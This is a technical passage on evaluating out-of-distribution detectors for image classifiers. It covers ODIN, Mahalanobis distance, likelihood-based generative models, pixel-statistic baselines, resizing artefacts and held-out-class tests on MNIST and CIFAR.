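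Liang and colleagues found this pattern in networks trained on CIFAR-10. For a photograph of a dog, the logit for "cat" was close behind the top one and the logits for vehicles were far below. For an OOD image with one large logit, the rest tended to bunch together. At moderate temperatures, the score is roughly proportional to U₁ − U₂ / 2T, where U₂ is the average of the squared gaps. ID images tend to have a larger U₂, so the second term lowers their scores more, and raising T shrinks it. The benefit of raising T levelled off above about 100.

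For a small ε, perturbing the pixels raises log S by about ε times the sum of the absolute values of its gradient. An image therefore gains more if its score responds strongly to small changes in the pixels. On CIFAR-10 networks, in-distribution images tended to have larger gradients than out-of-distribution images with the same score, so the perturbation widened the gap between the two groups' scores.

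On MNIST, Liang and colleagues set T to 1,000 and ε to 0, so their results come from temperature scaling alone. ODIN reached an AUROC of 100.0% on Omniglot, the greyscale photographs and both noises, and 98.2% on notMNIST. But the baseline already had an FPR95 of 0.2% on Omniglot and 0.0% on both noises, so a better detector had almost no errors left to remove. Only notMNIST left room for a comparison, with ODIN reducing FPR95 from 10.3% to 8.7%.

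The network in Abdelzad and colleagues' early-layer study left more room for improvement, and ODIN reduced its FPR95 from 6.9% to 4.8% on Omniglot, from 1.7% to 0.1% on Gaussian noise and from 3.8% to 0.8% on uniform noise. They tuned the perturbation size ε separately for each OOD set, but the perturbation changed only the Omniglot result, raising AUROC from 98.6% to 98.8%.

Like MSP, ODIN has the weakness that its score does not depend on the overall level of the logits, whatever the temperature. That level was the cue that separated noise from digits in Aigrain and Detyniecki's network.

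### Mahalanobis distance and the choice of layer

A detector can also bypass the probabilities and measure how far an image's internal features lie from those of the training digits. Kimin Lee and colleagues proposed the best-known version in 2018. It treats the features of each class as a cloud of points with a multivariate Gaussian shape. The training images give a mean μ_c for each class c and a covariance matrix Σ, which describes how widely the features vary and how they vary together. For an image with features h, the detector computes the squared Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean,

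D² = min over c of (h − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (h − μ_c)

and uses −D² as the score, so that images closer to a class mean score higher.

Σ⁻¹ rescales each difference from the class mean by how much the feature usually varies. If two uncorrelated features have standard deviations of 2 and 0.1, an image that differs from the mean by 1 in only the first feature has a squared distance of (1/2)² = 0.25, while an image that differs by 1 in only the second has a squared distance of (1/0.1)² = 100, even though both are the same ordinary distance from the mean.

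The result depends on which features go into h. The last layers of a classifier can discard much of what separates a digit from a non-digit. In their early-layer study, Abdelzad and colleagues computed the Mahalanobis distance from the logits, with an input perturbation like ODIN's. AUROC was 97.4% on Omniglot, 77.7% on Gaussian noise and 78.2% on uniform noise. Both noise scores were about 20 points below those of MSP. They had tuned the perturbation on part of each OOD set, and without it the scores fell to 91.7%, 66.3% and 72.1%.

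Their own detector takes features from an early layer, the second convolutional layer. Each channel of a convolutional layer records how strongly one small pattern appears at each position in the image. The detector averages the absolute values in each channel over all positions, which leaves one number per channel. A one-class support vector machine then learns a boundary around the values that the training digits produce. They chose the layer using Fashion-MNIST as an example of OOD data, without using noise or Omniglot. The detector reached an AUROC of 100.0% and an FPR95 of 0.0% on Omniglot and both types of noise.

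Both the layer and the method changed, the latter from a Mahalanobis distance to a support vector machine, so the MNIST results don't show how much of the improvement came from using an earlier layer. Abdelzad and colleagues provide better evidence from a CIFAR-10 network, where they applied the support vector machine to one layer after another. The same early layer gave the lowest error on all four OOD sets they tried.

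The early-layer detector's perfect score on Omniglot also warrants scrutiny, because a detector that responds to shape should make some errors on characters that look like digits. Averaging over positions discards the arrangement of the strokes and keeps only how much of each small pattern the image contains. That amount depends heavily on line width and on how faint the lines became when the drawings were shrunk. The detector may have learned what MNIST ink looks like and little about which characters are digits.

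Vernekar and colleagues also tested several of these detectors, on a different MNIST classifier. Two of them rely on dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units. Monte Carlo dropout runs the image through the network many times, with different units off each time, and averages the predictions. Mutual information measures how much those runs disagree. The first figure in each cell comes from Vernekar and colleagues and the second from Abdelzad and colleagues' early-layer study.

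| Detector | Omniglot | Gaussian noise | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 100.0% / 97.6% | 100.0% / 98.9% | 100.0% / 98.1% |
| Monte Carlo dropout | 100.0% / 97.8% | 100.0% / 98.7% | 100.0% / 97.5% |
| ODIN | 100.0% / 98.8% | 100.0% / 100.0% | 100.0% / 99.7% |
| Mutual information | 84.5% / 97.6% | 17.2% / 96.7% | 45.2% / 95.2% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 19.8% / 97.4% | 50.9% / 77.7% | 65.0% / 78.2% |

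The first three detectors vary by less than three points between the studies, but the other two vary by almost 80 points in the worst cases. Mutual information measures how much the runs disagree, so it can fail on noise when all the runs give similarly uncertain predictions. On Vernekar and colleagues' network, the averaged predictions separated noise from digits perfectly, so the network was less confident on noise, but the predictions evidently varied little between runs.

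The Mahalanobis score of 19.8% on Omniglot means that unfamiliar characters usually lay closer to a class mean than genuine digits did. This can happen because a typical point in a ten-dimensional Gaussian has a squared distance of about 10 from the mean, and almost no points lie near the mean itself. An OOD image with average features can therefore lie closer to the mean than nearly every real digit and receive a better score.

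The figure also depends on the training classes. When Vernekar and colleagues trained a classifier on only the digits 0 to 4, Mahalanobis distance scored 100.0% on Omniglot, 97.5% on Gaussian noise and 95.9% on uniform noise. The optimiser matters too. In their study of optimisers, Abdelzad and colleagues found that neither MSP nor Mahalanobis distance was consistently better on uniform noise. They suggested that only some optimisers produce features with the Gaussian shape that Mahalanobis distance assumes. On a measure that combined FPR95 with its variation across seven optimisers, ODIN did best on both kinds of noise and Monte Carlo dropout did best on Omniglot.

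### Why ReLU networks grow confident far from the data

High confidence on strange inputs comes partly from how common networks are built. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* for networks that use the ReLU activation function, which keeps positive values and replaces negative ones with zero.

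The proof begins with the shape of the function that such a network computes. As long as the same units are positive, every layer only multiplies, adds and passes values on, so the logits are a linear function of the pixels plus a constant:

f(x) = Vx + a

where V has one row per class. When a unit switches between zero and positive, V and a change. The input space therefore consists of a finite number of regions with flat sides, and each region has its own V and a.

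Now take an input x and multiply all its values by a growing number α. The inputs αx form a straight ray that starts at zero and passes through x. Each region is convex, so the ray can't return to one that it has left. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some value of α the ray stays in one region forever. From there on, the gap between the logits of classes k and j is

f_k(αx) − f_j(αx) = α (v_k − v_j)·x + (a_k − a_j)

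where v_k and v_j are rows of V. If no two rows are identical, then for almost every x one class k has a larger value of v_k·x than all the others. Its lead over every other class grows in proportion to α, while the constants stay fixed, and its softmax probability

1 / (1 + Σ_{j≠k} exp(−(f_k(αx) − f_j(αx))))

approaches 1. The exceptions, where two classes tie exactly, lie on flat surfaces with no volume.

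For example, if the top digit's logit exceeds each of the other nine by 2α, its probability is 1 / (1 + 9e^(−2α)), which is 45% at α = 1, 98% at α = 3 and 99.96% at α = 5. Scaling up the image raises the probability without adding evidence for the digit.

Temperature scaling does not prevent this. If the logits are divided by 1,000, α must be about 1,000 times larger to produce the same confidence. ODIN's average gap also grows without limit along the ray. Hein and colleagues contrast this behavior with that of radial basis function networks, whose outputs are sums of terms that shrink with distance from the training points. Far from the data, all the terms vanish, so the logits become equal and each of ten classes gets a probability of about 10%.

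Hein and colleagues point out that the theorem does not directly apply to ordinary images, because pixel values must stay between 0 and 1. The ray leaves that range once the brightest pixel passes 1, and most MNIST digits contain white or nearly white pixels, so α can hardly rise above 1. The same is true for noise images. With black as zero, a typical digit has a length (the square root of the sum of its squared pixel values) of about 9, while the longest valid image, which is entirely white, has a length of 28. Nothing guarantees that the last region of the ray begins within the valid range, or that the logit gaps are large there.

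The theorem also gives no distance at which confidence must be high. The points in Vernekar and colleagues' sphere test were as far from the origin as the farthest MNIST image and lay partly outside the valid pixel range. MSP still separated them from digits with an AUROC of 99.3%, and ODIN did so with 99.8%, so leaving the valid range evidently did not make this network as confident as it was on digits. The theorem does not cover Hendrycks and Gimpel's network because it used GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, although the two functions are nearly the same for large values.

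The theorem shows that ordinary training leaves confidence uncontrolled away from the data. Hein and colleagues therefore filled half of every training batch with noise images, which they made by shuffling the pixels of training images or drawing pixels at random and then blurring the result. They also changed the training objective to penalise high confidence on those images. In a stronger version, an optimiser changed each pixel of a noise image by at most 0.3, searching for the image on which the classifier was most confident, and the objective penalised high confidence on that image instead.

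Vernekar and colleagues used the idea of an eleventh output for "not a digit". They used a generative model of the digits to make images just outside the range of normal ones. They made some by altering real digits in ways that digits rarely vary, and others by decoding unusual combinations of the model's internal variables. A classifier trained on these images as an extra class scored 100.0% on Omniglot, notMNIST and both kinds of noise, and lost little accuracy on digits. They had chosen its settings partly by the AUROC on notMNIST, so the notMNIST score is not fully independent.

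Training a classifier on noise may be worthwhile, but similar noise is then familiar data, so a good score on it doesn't show how the classifier handles unfamiliar data.

### Generative models and likelihood

A detector can also score a new image by its likelihood under a generative model, which learns the distribution of the training images. Since the model learns only from digits, one would expect it to give digits a high likelihood and everything else a low one.

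In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?*, Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2018) showed that this expectation can fail badly. They trained Glow, a model that turns images into simple random variables through reversible steps and can therefore compute exact likelihoods. They reported results in bits per dimension, which for greyscale images is the average number of bits needed to encode a pixel under the model, so fewer bits mean a higher likelihood. A Glow trained on Fashion-MNIST needed 2.96 bits per pixel for new clothing images and 1.83 for MNIST digits, which were not in its training data. Over 784 pixels the difference is about 880 bits, so the model gave a typical digit a likelihood about 2⁸⁸⁰ times that of a typical item of clothing.

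The whole distribution of digit scores was shifted, so a few odd images did not cause the effect. Two other models, PixelCNN and a variational autoencoder (VAE), behaved the same way. The effect was not symmetric. A Glow trained on CIFAR-10 photographs scored house numbers higher than photographs, but one trained on house numbers did not score photographs higher. For flows of a restricted type, Nalisnick and colleagues traced the difference to the means and variances of the pixel values in the two datasets and to the curvature of the model. *Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection*, a 2021 paper, summarises the pattern as a tendency for models to score OOD data higher when it is "simpler" than the training set.

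This pattern makes noise about the easiest possible test for a digit classifier. No model can encode data in fewer bits, on average, than the data's entropy, which measures its unpredictability. Uniform noise with 256 grey levels has an entropy of exactly 8 bits per pixel. Clipped Gaussian noise has about 4.6, since many of its pixels are pure black or pure white. A Glow model trained on MNIST averaged 1.26 bits per pixel on test digits. Its average on either kind of noise must be several times higher, so a likelihood detector can pass the noise test whatever the model has learned about digits.

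A detector that relies on likelihood is most at risk of failing on images simpler than a digit. An all-black image has almost nothing to encode, so a model trained on white strokes against black is likely to give it a higher likelihood than any digit, and the detector would accept an empty box on a form. Omniglot characters could get higher or lower likelihoods than digits. A complicated character has more strokes to encode than a digit, but careless shrinking leaves its lines thin and faint, with less to encode.

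In *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019) argued, with supporting experiments, that the problem arises because an image's complexity influences its likelihood too much.

Their remedy compares the model with an ordinary lossless image compressor:

score = bits under the model − bits under the compressor

where a higher score means that the image is more likely to be OOD. A model trained on digits should encode digits in fewer bits than a general-purpose compressor does, which makes the score negative. An all-black image takes few bits under both, so the score is near zero and the image no longer benefits from being simple. Noise takes many bits under both, but the model has no advantage over the compressor there. Serrà and colleagues found that the corrected score matched or beat existing detectors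 on a wide range of datasets.

Another remedy is to reject inputs whose likelihood is unusually high as well as those whose likelihood is unusually low, as Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality*. As with the empty centre in the Mahalanobis example, the most probable point need not be typical. A standard Gaussian in 784 dimensions has its highest density at the origin, yet almost all its samples lie about 28 units away. For an MNIST model, a typicality test would accept images that need about as many bits to encode as digits do, and would reject noise for needing too many bits and a blank image for needing too few. The test solved several of the hard cases from the 2018 paper, but it cannot reject an OOD image that needs the same number of bits as a digit.

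*Hierarchical VAEs Know What They Don't Know* (2021) attributes the problem to local features such as edges, which account for most of the likelihood. These features are much the same for digits and clothing, so a model trained on one dataset can encode the other well. A hierarchical VAE describes an image at several levels, from local detail to overall content. The paper's score is a ratio of two likelihoods, designed so that an image must fit the training data at every level and low-level detail cannot outweigh the rest. The score performed well on the known failure cases.

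*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) also found the effect of complexity in diffusion models, a newer type of model that generates images by removing noise step by step, and proposed a likelihood ratio that corrects for the effect. *Optimizing Latent Dimension Allocation in Hierarchical VAEs* (2025) examines how to divide a hierarchical VAE's internal variables among its levels for OOD detection.

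## Checking whether pixel statistics alone solve the test

Before trusting an OOD test set, an evaluator should find out whether a rule that contains no information about digits can solve it. If average brightness alone separates the OOD images from the digits, for example, a near-perfect AUROC on that set is no evidence that a detector recognises unfamiliar shapes. The check takes a few lines of code and needs no classifier:

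1. For every MNIST test digit and every OOD image, compute some simple statistics on the image exactly as the classifier receives it. Good ones to start with are average brightness, vector length, the correlation between neighbouring pixels, and file size after lossless compression.
2. Use the value of each statistic as a detector score and compute the AUROC.
3. Compute the AUROC again with a score that is higher the closer an image's value lies to the average for the training digits.
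4. Treat any AUROC far from 50%, in either direction, as a warning.

An AUROC of 0% is as bad a sign as 100%, because it also means perfect separation, with the order reversed. Serrà and colleagues got both results when they used compressed PNG file size to detect images that were OOD relative to CIFAR-10 photographs, counting larger files as more likely to be OOD. AUROC was 100% on uniform noise, which compresses worse than photographs, and 0% on both Omniglot and MNIST, whose written characters compress better. It was 48% on CIFAR-100, which contains the same kind of photographs as CIFAR-10.

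### Random noise

Mean brightness alone separates uniform noise from MNIST digits. The average of a noise image's 784 independent pixels is about 0.50, with a standard deviation of about 0.01 between images, while MNIST digits average about 0.13. A threshold of 0.42 lies nearly eight standard deviations below the noise average. Hardly any digit can reach it, because MNIST digits fit in a 20-by-20 box, which holds 400 of the 784 pixels, and that box would need an average brightness of 0.82. The same threshold works for clipped Gaussian noise, whose mean brightness varies by about 0.015 between images. Brightness therefore gives an AUROC of practically 100% on both kinds of noise, as good as the best trained detectors.

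Vector length gives the same result. The typical length is the square root of 784 times the mean squared pixel value, which equals the squared average plus the squared standard deviation:

- uniform noise: √(784 × 0.333) ≈ 16.2
- clipped Gaussian noise: √(784 × 0.435) ≈ 18.5
- MNIST digits: √(784 × 0.112) ≈ 9.4

Neighbouring pixels in noise are independent, so their correlation is zero on average. An image has 756 pairs of horizontal neighbours, which gives a standard deviation of about 0.04. In a digit, a white pixel usually has another one beside it. As a rough estimate, suppose that vertical strokes two pixels wide cover 13% of the image. Half of the white pixels then have a white pixel to their right, and the correlation is

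(0.065 − 0.13²) / (0.13 × 0.87) ≈ 0.43

Wider strokes, horizontal strokes and grey edges all raise it further, so noise and digits hardly overlap on this measure either.

Compressed file size also separates noise from MNIST digits. Because of its entropy, uniform noise can't be losslessly compressed below an average of 784 bytes per image, and the limit for clipped Gaussian noise is about 450. The compressed download of the MNIST training images averages about 165 bytes per image.

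### Omniglot before and after reversing the ink

For Omniglot, the same statistics can be roughly estimated from the length and width of the lines. If a character's strokes total 280 pixels in length in the original 105-by-105 drawing and are 3 pixels wide, they cover 840 of 11,025 pixels, or about 8%. With dark ink on white, average brightness is about 0.92, far above that of any digit. Inverting the image lowers it to about 0.08, which is still below the 0.13 of a typical digit. But a thin 1 also has little ink, so the two ranges overlap and brightness becomes a much weaker cue.

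The table compares these estimates with the figures for digits and noise. The Omniglot rows assume that the evaluator shrinks the drawings by averaging.

| Images | Average brightness | Typical length | Neighbour correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 0.13 | 9.4 | above 0.4 |
| Uniform noise | 0.50 | 16.2 | 0 |
| Clipped Gaussian noise | 0.50 | 18.5 | 0 |
| Uniform noise, made after normalisation | 0.28 | 8.4 | 0 |
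| Standard normal noise, made after normalisation | 0.13 | 9.4 | 0 |
| Omniglot, dark ink on white | 0.92 | 26 | positive |
| Omniglot, ink reversed | 0.08 | 6 | positive |

Standard normal noise made after normalisation matches the digits in brightness and length, but neighbour correlation still distinguishes it from them. The third step of the check needs care because AUROC can come out well below 50%, as it does for the brightness of this noise. That brightness hardly varies between images, so nearly every noise image is closer to the digits' average than a typical digit is.

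Reversing the ink leaves several differences between Omniglot characters and digits. One is that the shrunken lines are faint. Along a plain stretch of line, no pixel can be much brighter than 0.8, whereas most digits contain pure white, so the value of the brightest pixel may separate many of the images.

Size and position can be even stronger cues, because MNIST's preparation makes them almost constant. For example, nearly every digit's centre of mass lies within about a pixel of the image's centre. An Omniglot character drawn 10 pixels off centre is still 2.7 pixels off after the evaluator shrinks the whole frame. A rule that measures only this distance would accept almost all digits and reject that character, whatever its shape.

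Photographs are no harder than noise to separate from digits using pixel statistics. In *OpenOOD*, Yang and colleagues note that the textures, objects and scenes in the far-OOD part of their MNIST benchmark obviously differ in style from MNIST. A photograph usually fills its frame, while a digit has a black border, so the average brightness of the outermost pixels is probably enough to tell them apart.

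### A baseline that models single pixel values

Ahmed and Courville (2020), in *Detecting Semantic Anomalies*, ran this kind of check on five standard OOD sets for CIFAR-10. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians (a weighted sum of three bell curves) to the pixel values in each colour channel, then scored each image by its likelihood under this model. The model treats every pixel separately, so it has no information about edges, shapes or objects.

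They reported average precision instead of AUROC. This measure treats OOD as the positive class. Precision is the share of rejected images that are OOD, and recall is the share of OOD images that the detector rejects. Going through the images from most to least suspicious, one adds up the precision at each step, weighted by the increase in recall:

average precision = Σₖ precisionₖ × (recallₖ − recallₖ₋₁)

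In the earlier AUROC example, the four digits scored 0.99, 0.98, 0.95 and 0.90, and the three OOD images scored 0.97, 0.85 and 0.60. Ranked from the lowest score up, the first two images are both OOD, so precision is 100% at each. The third OOD image comes fifth, after two digits, where precision is 3/5, or 60%. Each OOD image adds a third to recall, so average precision is (100 + 100 + 60) / 3, or 87%.

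Random scores give an average precision about equal to the share of OOD images in the test, which is 3/7, or 43%, in this example. This chance level changes with that share, unlike the chance level of AUROC.

| OOD images | Average precision of the pixel mixture | Chance level |
|---|---|---|
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 96.8% | about 50% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 99.0% | about 50% |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1% | about 50% |
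| LSUN, resized | 99.8% | about 50% |
| iSUN | 99.2% | about 50% |
| Held-out CIFAR-10 class, average of ten | 11.2% | 10% |

TinyImageNet contains photographs of objects, and LSUN and iSUN contain scenes. The chance level is about 50% if Ahmed and Courville used the full sets, which are about as large as the CIFAR-10 test set. In the last row, each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes in turn served as the OOD class, so a tenth of the test images were OOD.

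Comparing 99% with 11% exaggerates the contrast because the chance levels differ. Even so, the mixture closed nearly all of the gap between chance and a perfect score on four of the sets, but scored only about one point above chance on held-out classes. MSP on a trained classifier did better on held-out classes, averaging 34.9%. Single pixel values therefore contain almost none of the information that separates a held-out class from the other nine.

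Cropped LSUN is easier than its low score with the pixel mixture suggests. Ahmed and Courville inspected the images and found that most were patches of uniform colour and texture. They explain that the pixel values have a similar average to those of CIFAR-10 but vary less, so the mixture gives them a high likelihood. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Neural Rendering Generative Models* (2019) describes a similar effect in a far more complex model, which gave photographs with dull backgrounds a higher likelihood than high-contrast ones. When Ahmed and Courville scored the LSUN images by the strength of their edges instead, average precision rose to about 87.5%. An evaluator who tried only the pixel mixture would have missed that another trivial statistic largely solves the set.

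### Resizing artefacts

The resized sets were easy partly because of a mistake in their preparation. Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020), in *CSI*, found that the resized LSUN and ImageNet sets released by Liang and colleagues contained artificial noise from a faulty resizing operation. To test how much this noise mattered, they built a detector that measures only smoothness. It first computes an image's total variation, the sum of squared differences between neighbouring pixels:

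TV(x) = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ)², over all pairs of neighbouring pixels i and j

The detector is more likely to reject an image the further this value is from the average for the training images. Tack and colleagues made new versions of both sets by resizing the images correctly. The table gives AUROC on the original and repaired sets, with CIFAR-10 as the ID data.

| Detector | LSUN, original | LSUN, repaired | ImageNet, original | ImageNet, repaired |
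|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoothness | 95.7% | 44.1% | 90.5% | 52.8% |
| MSP on an ordinary classifier | 90.7% | 87.5% | 88.3% | 87.4% |
| Network trained to recognise rotations and shifts | 92.8% | 81.6% | 94.2% | 86.7% |
| CSI, trained without class labels | 97.5% | 90.3% | 97.6% | 93.3% |

On the original sets, smoothness alone beat MSP on a trained classifier. The artefacts also changed the ranking of the trained detectors. The network trained on rotations and shifts beat MSP on both original sets but did worse than it on both repaired ones, so comparing the two on the original data would have led to the wrong conclusion about which handles unfamiliar photographs better.

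However, the repaired sets do not contain exactly the same photographs as the originals. Tack and colleagues drew new samples, and for ImageNet they left out four classes that overlap with CIFAR-10, so some of the change in the trained detectors' scores may come from the choice of images. But the smoothness score fell much too far for the choice of images to be the main explanation.

Even when resizing is done correctly, a detector can solve the test from pixel statistics if the evaluator resizes the wrong dataset. Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026), in *The Signal in the Noise*, cite an experiment by Heng and colleagues with CIFAR-10 and CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits at higher resolution. When Heng and colleagues enlarged the low-resolution images, their detector had an AUROC of 99.9%. When they shrank the high-resolution images instead, it fell to 50.2%. Enlarging blurs an image,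 and the detector evidently relied on the blur alone. An evaluator should therefore shrink Omniglot images to the size of MNIST images rather than enlarge the MNIST images.

### Simplicity bias in trained detectors

A trained detector could ignore such cues and respond only to content, but simplicity bias makes this less likely. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (2026) describes this bias as the tendency of training methods to find solutions that encode simple functions. It treats learning as compression, in which the best solution gives the shortest description of the data. Much of the research on simplicity bias concerns features that are easy to extract and predict the label in the training data but are unreliable elsewhere. How much a network relies on such a feature depends on the amount of training data.

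Dai, Chen and Yu (2026) argue in *Mitigating Simplicity Bias in OOD Detection through Object Co-occurrence Analysis* that simplicity bias explains why detectors do well on far-OOD data and badly on near-OOD data. They suggest that networks favour local cues that are easy to learn and overlook how the parts of a scene fit together. One of the detectors they tested on an ImageNet classifier had an AUROC of 97.1% on textures but only 60.1% on photographs from ImageNet classes outside the training set. Their own method, which looks for unusual combinations of objects, scored 91.5% on the textures and 73.2% on the photographs. These figures fit their explanation but do not establish it, because near-OOD classes also look more like the training classes, which would make them harder to detect even without simplicity bias.

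*ImageNet-OOD* (Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky, 2023) separated the two explanations better. It compared trained classes shown in unusual styles, such as paintings, with ordinary photographs of new classes. The two kinds of images were matched by their distance from the training data, measured in the features of a separate network. At similar distances, recent detectors reacted more strongly to the change of style than to the change of class. In one example, zooming in on an ostrich left the classifier's answer unchanged but lowered the image's rank under two detectors by almost 40%.

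They also ran the detectors on untrained networks with random weights and found that the scores still responded strongly to changes in appearance. An evaluator can easily repeat this experiment on MNIST by applying the detector under test to an untrained copy of the classifier, fitting any class means or thresholds as usual. If the detector still separates the OOD set from the digits, the separation cannot come from features that the classifier learned.

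Class labels may reduce a detector's dependence on simple cues. *On Out-of-distribution Detection with Energy-based Models* (2021) compares models that assign each image an energy, a score that is low for likely images. Models trained without labels relied on low-level features such as local pixel correlations, while models trained with labels relied more on content. Similarly, when Tack and colleagues repaired the test sets, the performance of MSP on a classifier trained with labels dropped the least.

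Simplicity bias can sometimes help a classifier. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) reports that strengthening it during fine-tuning raised accuracy on both ordinary and shifted test images, with relative gains of 5% to 10% on wildlife photographs. The shifted images still showed trained classes, so the task was to classify them correctly. A preference for simple features could help with that and still leave a detector unable to flag a new class.

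### Interpreting the result

If a simple statistic separates an OOD set from the digits, a high score on that set cannot show whether a detector responds to content. A rule that ignores content would score just as well, and a detector that recognises the shapes of digits should also reject noise, with the same AUROC of 100%. In the experiments of Tack and colleagues, the trained detectors still scored between 82% and 93% on the repaired sets, where smoothness was close to useless, so they had been using something besides smoothness, which their scores on the original sets could not show.

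Two further experiments can help to find out what a detector uses:

- **Compare images with equal statistics.** Sort the digits and the OOD images into narrow bands by average brightness, then compute the detector's AUROC within each band. If it stays as high as on the full set, differences in brightness do not explain the score. If it drops to about 50%, they probably do.
- **Change the digits.** Make the strokes of the MNIST test digits as thin and faint as those of the shrunken Omniglot characters. The correct class of a thin 7 is still 7. A detector that rejects thin digits about as often as Omniglot characters is responding to line width.

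Small departures from an AUROC of 50% can be due to chance. With 10,000 digits and 10,000 OOD images, the AUROC of a useless statistic has a standard deviation of about 0.4 percentage points, so 52% indicates a real difference, though a small one. With 500 of each, the standard deviation is 1.8 points, so 52% could easily be due to chance.

Even if every statistic gives about 50% on an OOD set, the set may still contain a simple cue that nobody measured, as the pixel mixture's low score on cropped LSUN shows. Passing the check rules out only explanations for a high score that are based on the measured statistics, so using more varied statistics rules out more explanations.

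### Matching the statistics and what remains

An evaluator can repair a test set by making the OOD images match the digits on each statistic that separates them. For noise, shuffling the pixels of MNIST digits is an easy way to match brightness. Each shuffled image has the same brightness, vector length and number of white pixels as the original digit. But its neighbouring pixels are almost uncorrelated, so total variation or file size will still separate it from a digit. Matching those statistics too would require arranging the white pixels into lines and curves, and the images would no longer be noise.

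Omniglot can be corrected more fully. After reversing the ink and matching size, position and line width, the evaluator should pair each character with a digit of nearly the same average brightness and drop any character or digit without a match. The original scans behind MNIST were black and white, and the digits gained grey edges from the smoothing applied when the dataset's makers shrank them. Omniglot characters need similar grey edges, or the share of grey pixels will separate the two sets. The evaluator should then run the whole check again, because correcting one statistic can change another, as when thickening the lines also increases brightness.

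Matching characters to digits on simple statistics such as brightness can also remove differences in content. Many Omniglot characters have more strokes than any digit, so at the same line width they contain more ink. Dropping every character with more ink than a digit would leave mostly simple shapes, which are also the most likely to be mistaken for digits. It is better to report results for the matched and unmatched characters separately.

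Other differences remain because the two collections have different origins. For example, adjusting brightness or size does not remove the wobble that drawing with a mouse left in Omniglot's lines. Yang, Zhang and Russakovsky warn that OOD photographs from a different source can also introduce hidden differences in appearance that detectors exploit, even when people have selected the images by hand. They therefore took their OOD images from the larger collection that also contained their training classes. Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out classes of the training dataset itself.

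## Building harder tests from held-out digits and related classes

In a held-out-class test, the evaluator trains the classifier on some classes of a dataset and uses the remaining classes as OOD images. Both groups share the same writers, scanner and preprocessing, so class is almost the only difference between them. Valdenegro-Toro recommends the method as a simple way to obtain OOD data from a single dataset. For MNIST, the evaluator could train on nine digits and check whether the detector rejects the tenth. Detectors usually score far lower on such a test than on noise, but the harder test is only worth running if it measures something that matters when the classifier is used.

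### The case for near-OOD tests

Ahmed and Courville argue that the OOD inputs of practical interest are new classes, and that a classifier should tolerate changes in appearance. Fort, Ren and Lakshminarayanan (2021) report in *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* that many detectors reach a high AUROC on far-OOD data but do worse on near-OOD data. Researchers therefore can't use a far-OOD test to rank detectors if nearly all of them pass it.

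Ahmed and Courville support their claim about new classes with examples: a naturalist uploads a photo of a species that an app does not know, a diagnostic tool receives a case of an unfamiliar disease, or a self-driving car meets a vehicle that moves in an unfamiliar way. The camera and image format are ordinary in each case. Winkens, Bunel and colleagues (2020), in *Contrastive Training for Improved Out-of-Distribution Detection*, state that near-OOD inputs are more common in practice. Their example is a medical system, which will often receive patients with unusual combinations of diseases but will seldom have a completely broken sensor.

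Neither paper counts how often each kind of input occurs, though, and even a count would not show how much harm each kind does. A broken scanner is rare, but it can spoil thousands of forms before anyone notices. An evaluator also can't assume that a detector which handles near-OOD inputs will handle strange ones. *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026) adds a group of "extreme-OOD" datasets to its benchmarks because some detectors still perform poorly on them. The examples therefore support adding near-OOD tests while keeping the others.

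Ahmed and Courville hold that a change in appearance, such as a different camera or stronger image compression, should not change a classifier's answer. Li and colleagues likewise want a model trained on handwritten digits to adapt to typed ones instead of flagging them. The task determines what counts as a change of content. A bed in a kitchen is an anomaly for a scene classifier, but an object classifier should still recognise the bed.

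This assumes that the classifier gets the altered images right. If a network trained on MNIST misreads half the digits in photographs of house numbers, rejecting those photographs is safer than accepting them. Winkens and colleagues note that in some applications an unfamiliar camera position or lighting could also make an input OOD. An evaluator can measure the classifier's accuracy on the altered digits. Rejecting them is mostly a mistake if accuracy is still high and mostly sensible if it has fallen sharply.

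In *Representation Trajectories Matters*, De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues (2026) ran 38 pretrained models on five ID datasets, including MNIST. They based their main comparison on the 152 of 190 model-dataset combinations that were not saturated. The counts they give for the other four datasets account for all 152, so they evidently excluded every MNIST result because there was too little error left to reduce.

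But a harder test ranks detectors only for the kind of input it contains. *RankOOD* (2025) compares detectors on a network trained on CIFAR-10, and its FPR figures appear to follow OpenOOD's convention of treating OOD as the positive class. A detector that guesses would score 95%. With MNIST digits as the OOD set, an ensemble of Mahalanobis distances from several layers had an FPR of 1.3%, compared with 23.6% for MSP. With CIFAR-100 photographs as the OOD set, the ensemble's FPR was 91.9%, barely better than guessing, and MSP's was 53.1%. The ensemble is the better choice for catching digits among photographs, but someone who ran only the near-OOD test, CIFAR-100, would have rejected it.

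Ahmed and Courville recommend holding out each class of a dataset in turn and averaging the results. They advise against a single fixed split because it may favour one method. They also advise against training on one class and treating all the others as OOD, since practical one-class problems usually involve subtle variations of one object. To test finer distinctions, they propose using small groups of related ImageNet classes, such as six kinds of spider or nine kinds of snake, again holding out one class at a time.

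### ODIN on 20 held-out classes

Liang and colleagues tested on held-out classes as well as their usual OOD sets, so their results show how much the choice of set matters. They randomly split CIFAR-100 into 80 classes for training and 20 for testing, and compared MSP with ODIN on the same trained networks. The table gives FPR95 for one of these networks, a wide residual network (WRN-28-10).

| OOD set | MSP | ODIN |
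|---|---|---|
| Gaussian noise | 100.0% | 0.4% |
| Uniform noise | 99.6% | 1.4% |
| LSUN, cropped | 74.4% | 45.5% |
| TinyImageNet, cropped | 71.3% | 46.7% |
| TinyImageNet, resized | 81.0% | 48.8% |
| LSUN, resized | 81.9% | 49.0% |
| iSUN | 82.7% | 51.1% |
| 20 held-out classes | 80.4% | 78.3% |
| Average | 83.9% | 40.2% |

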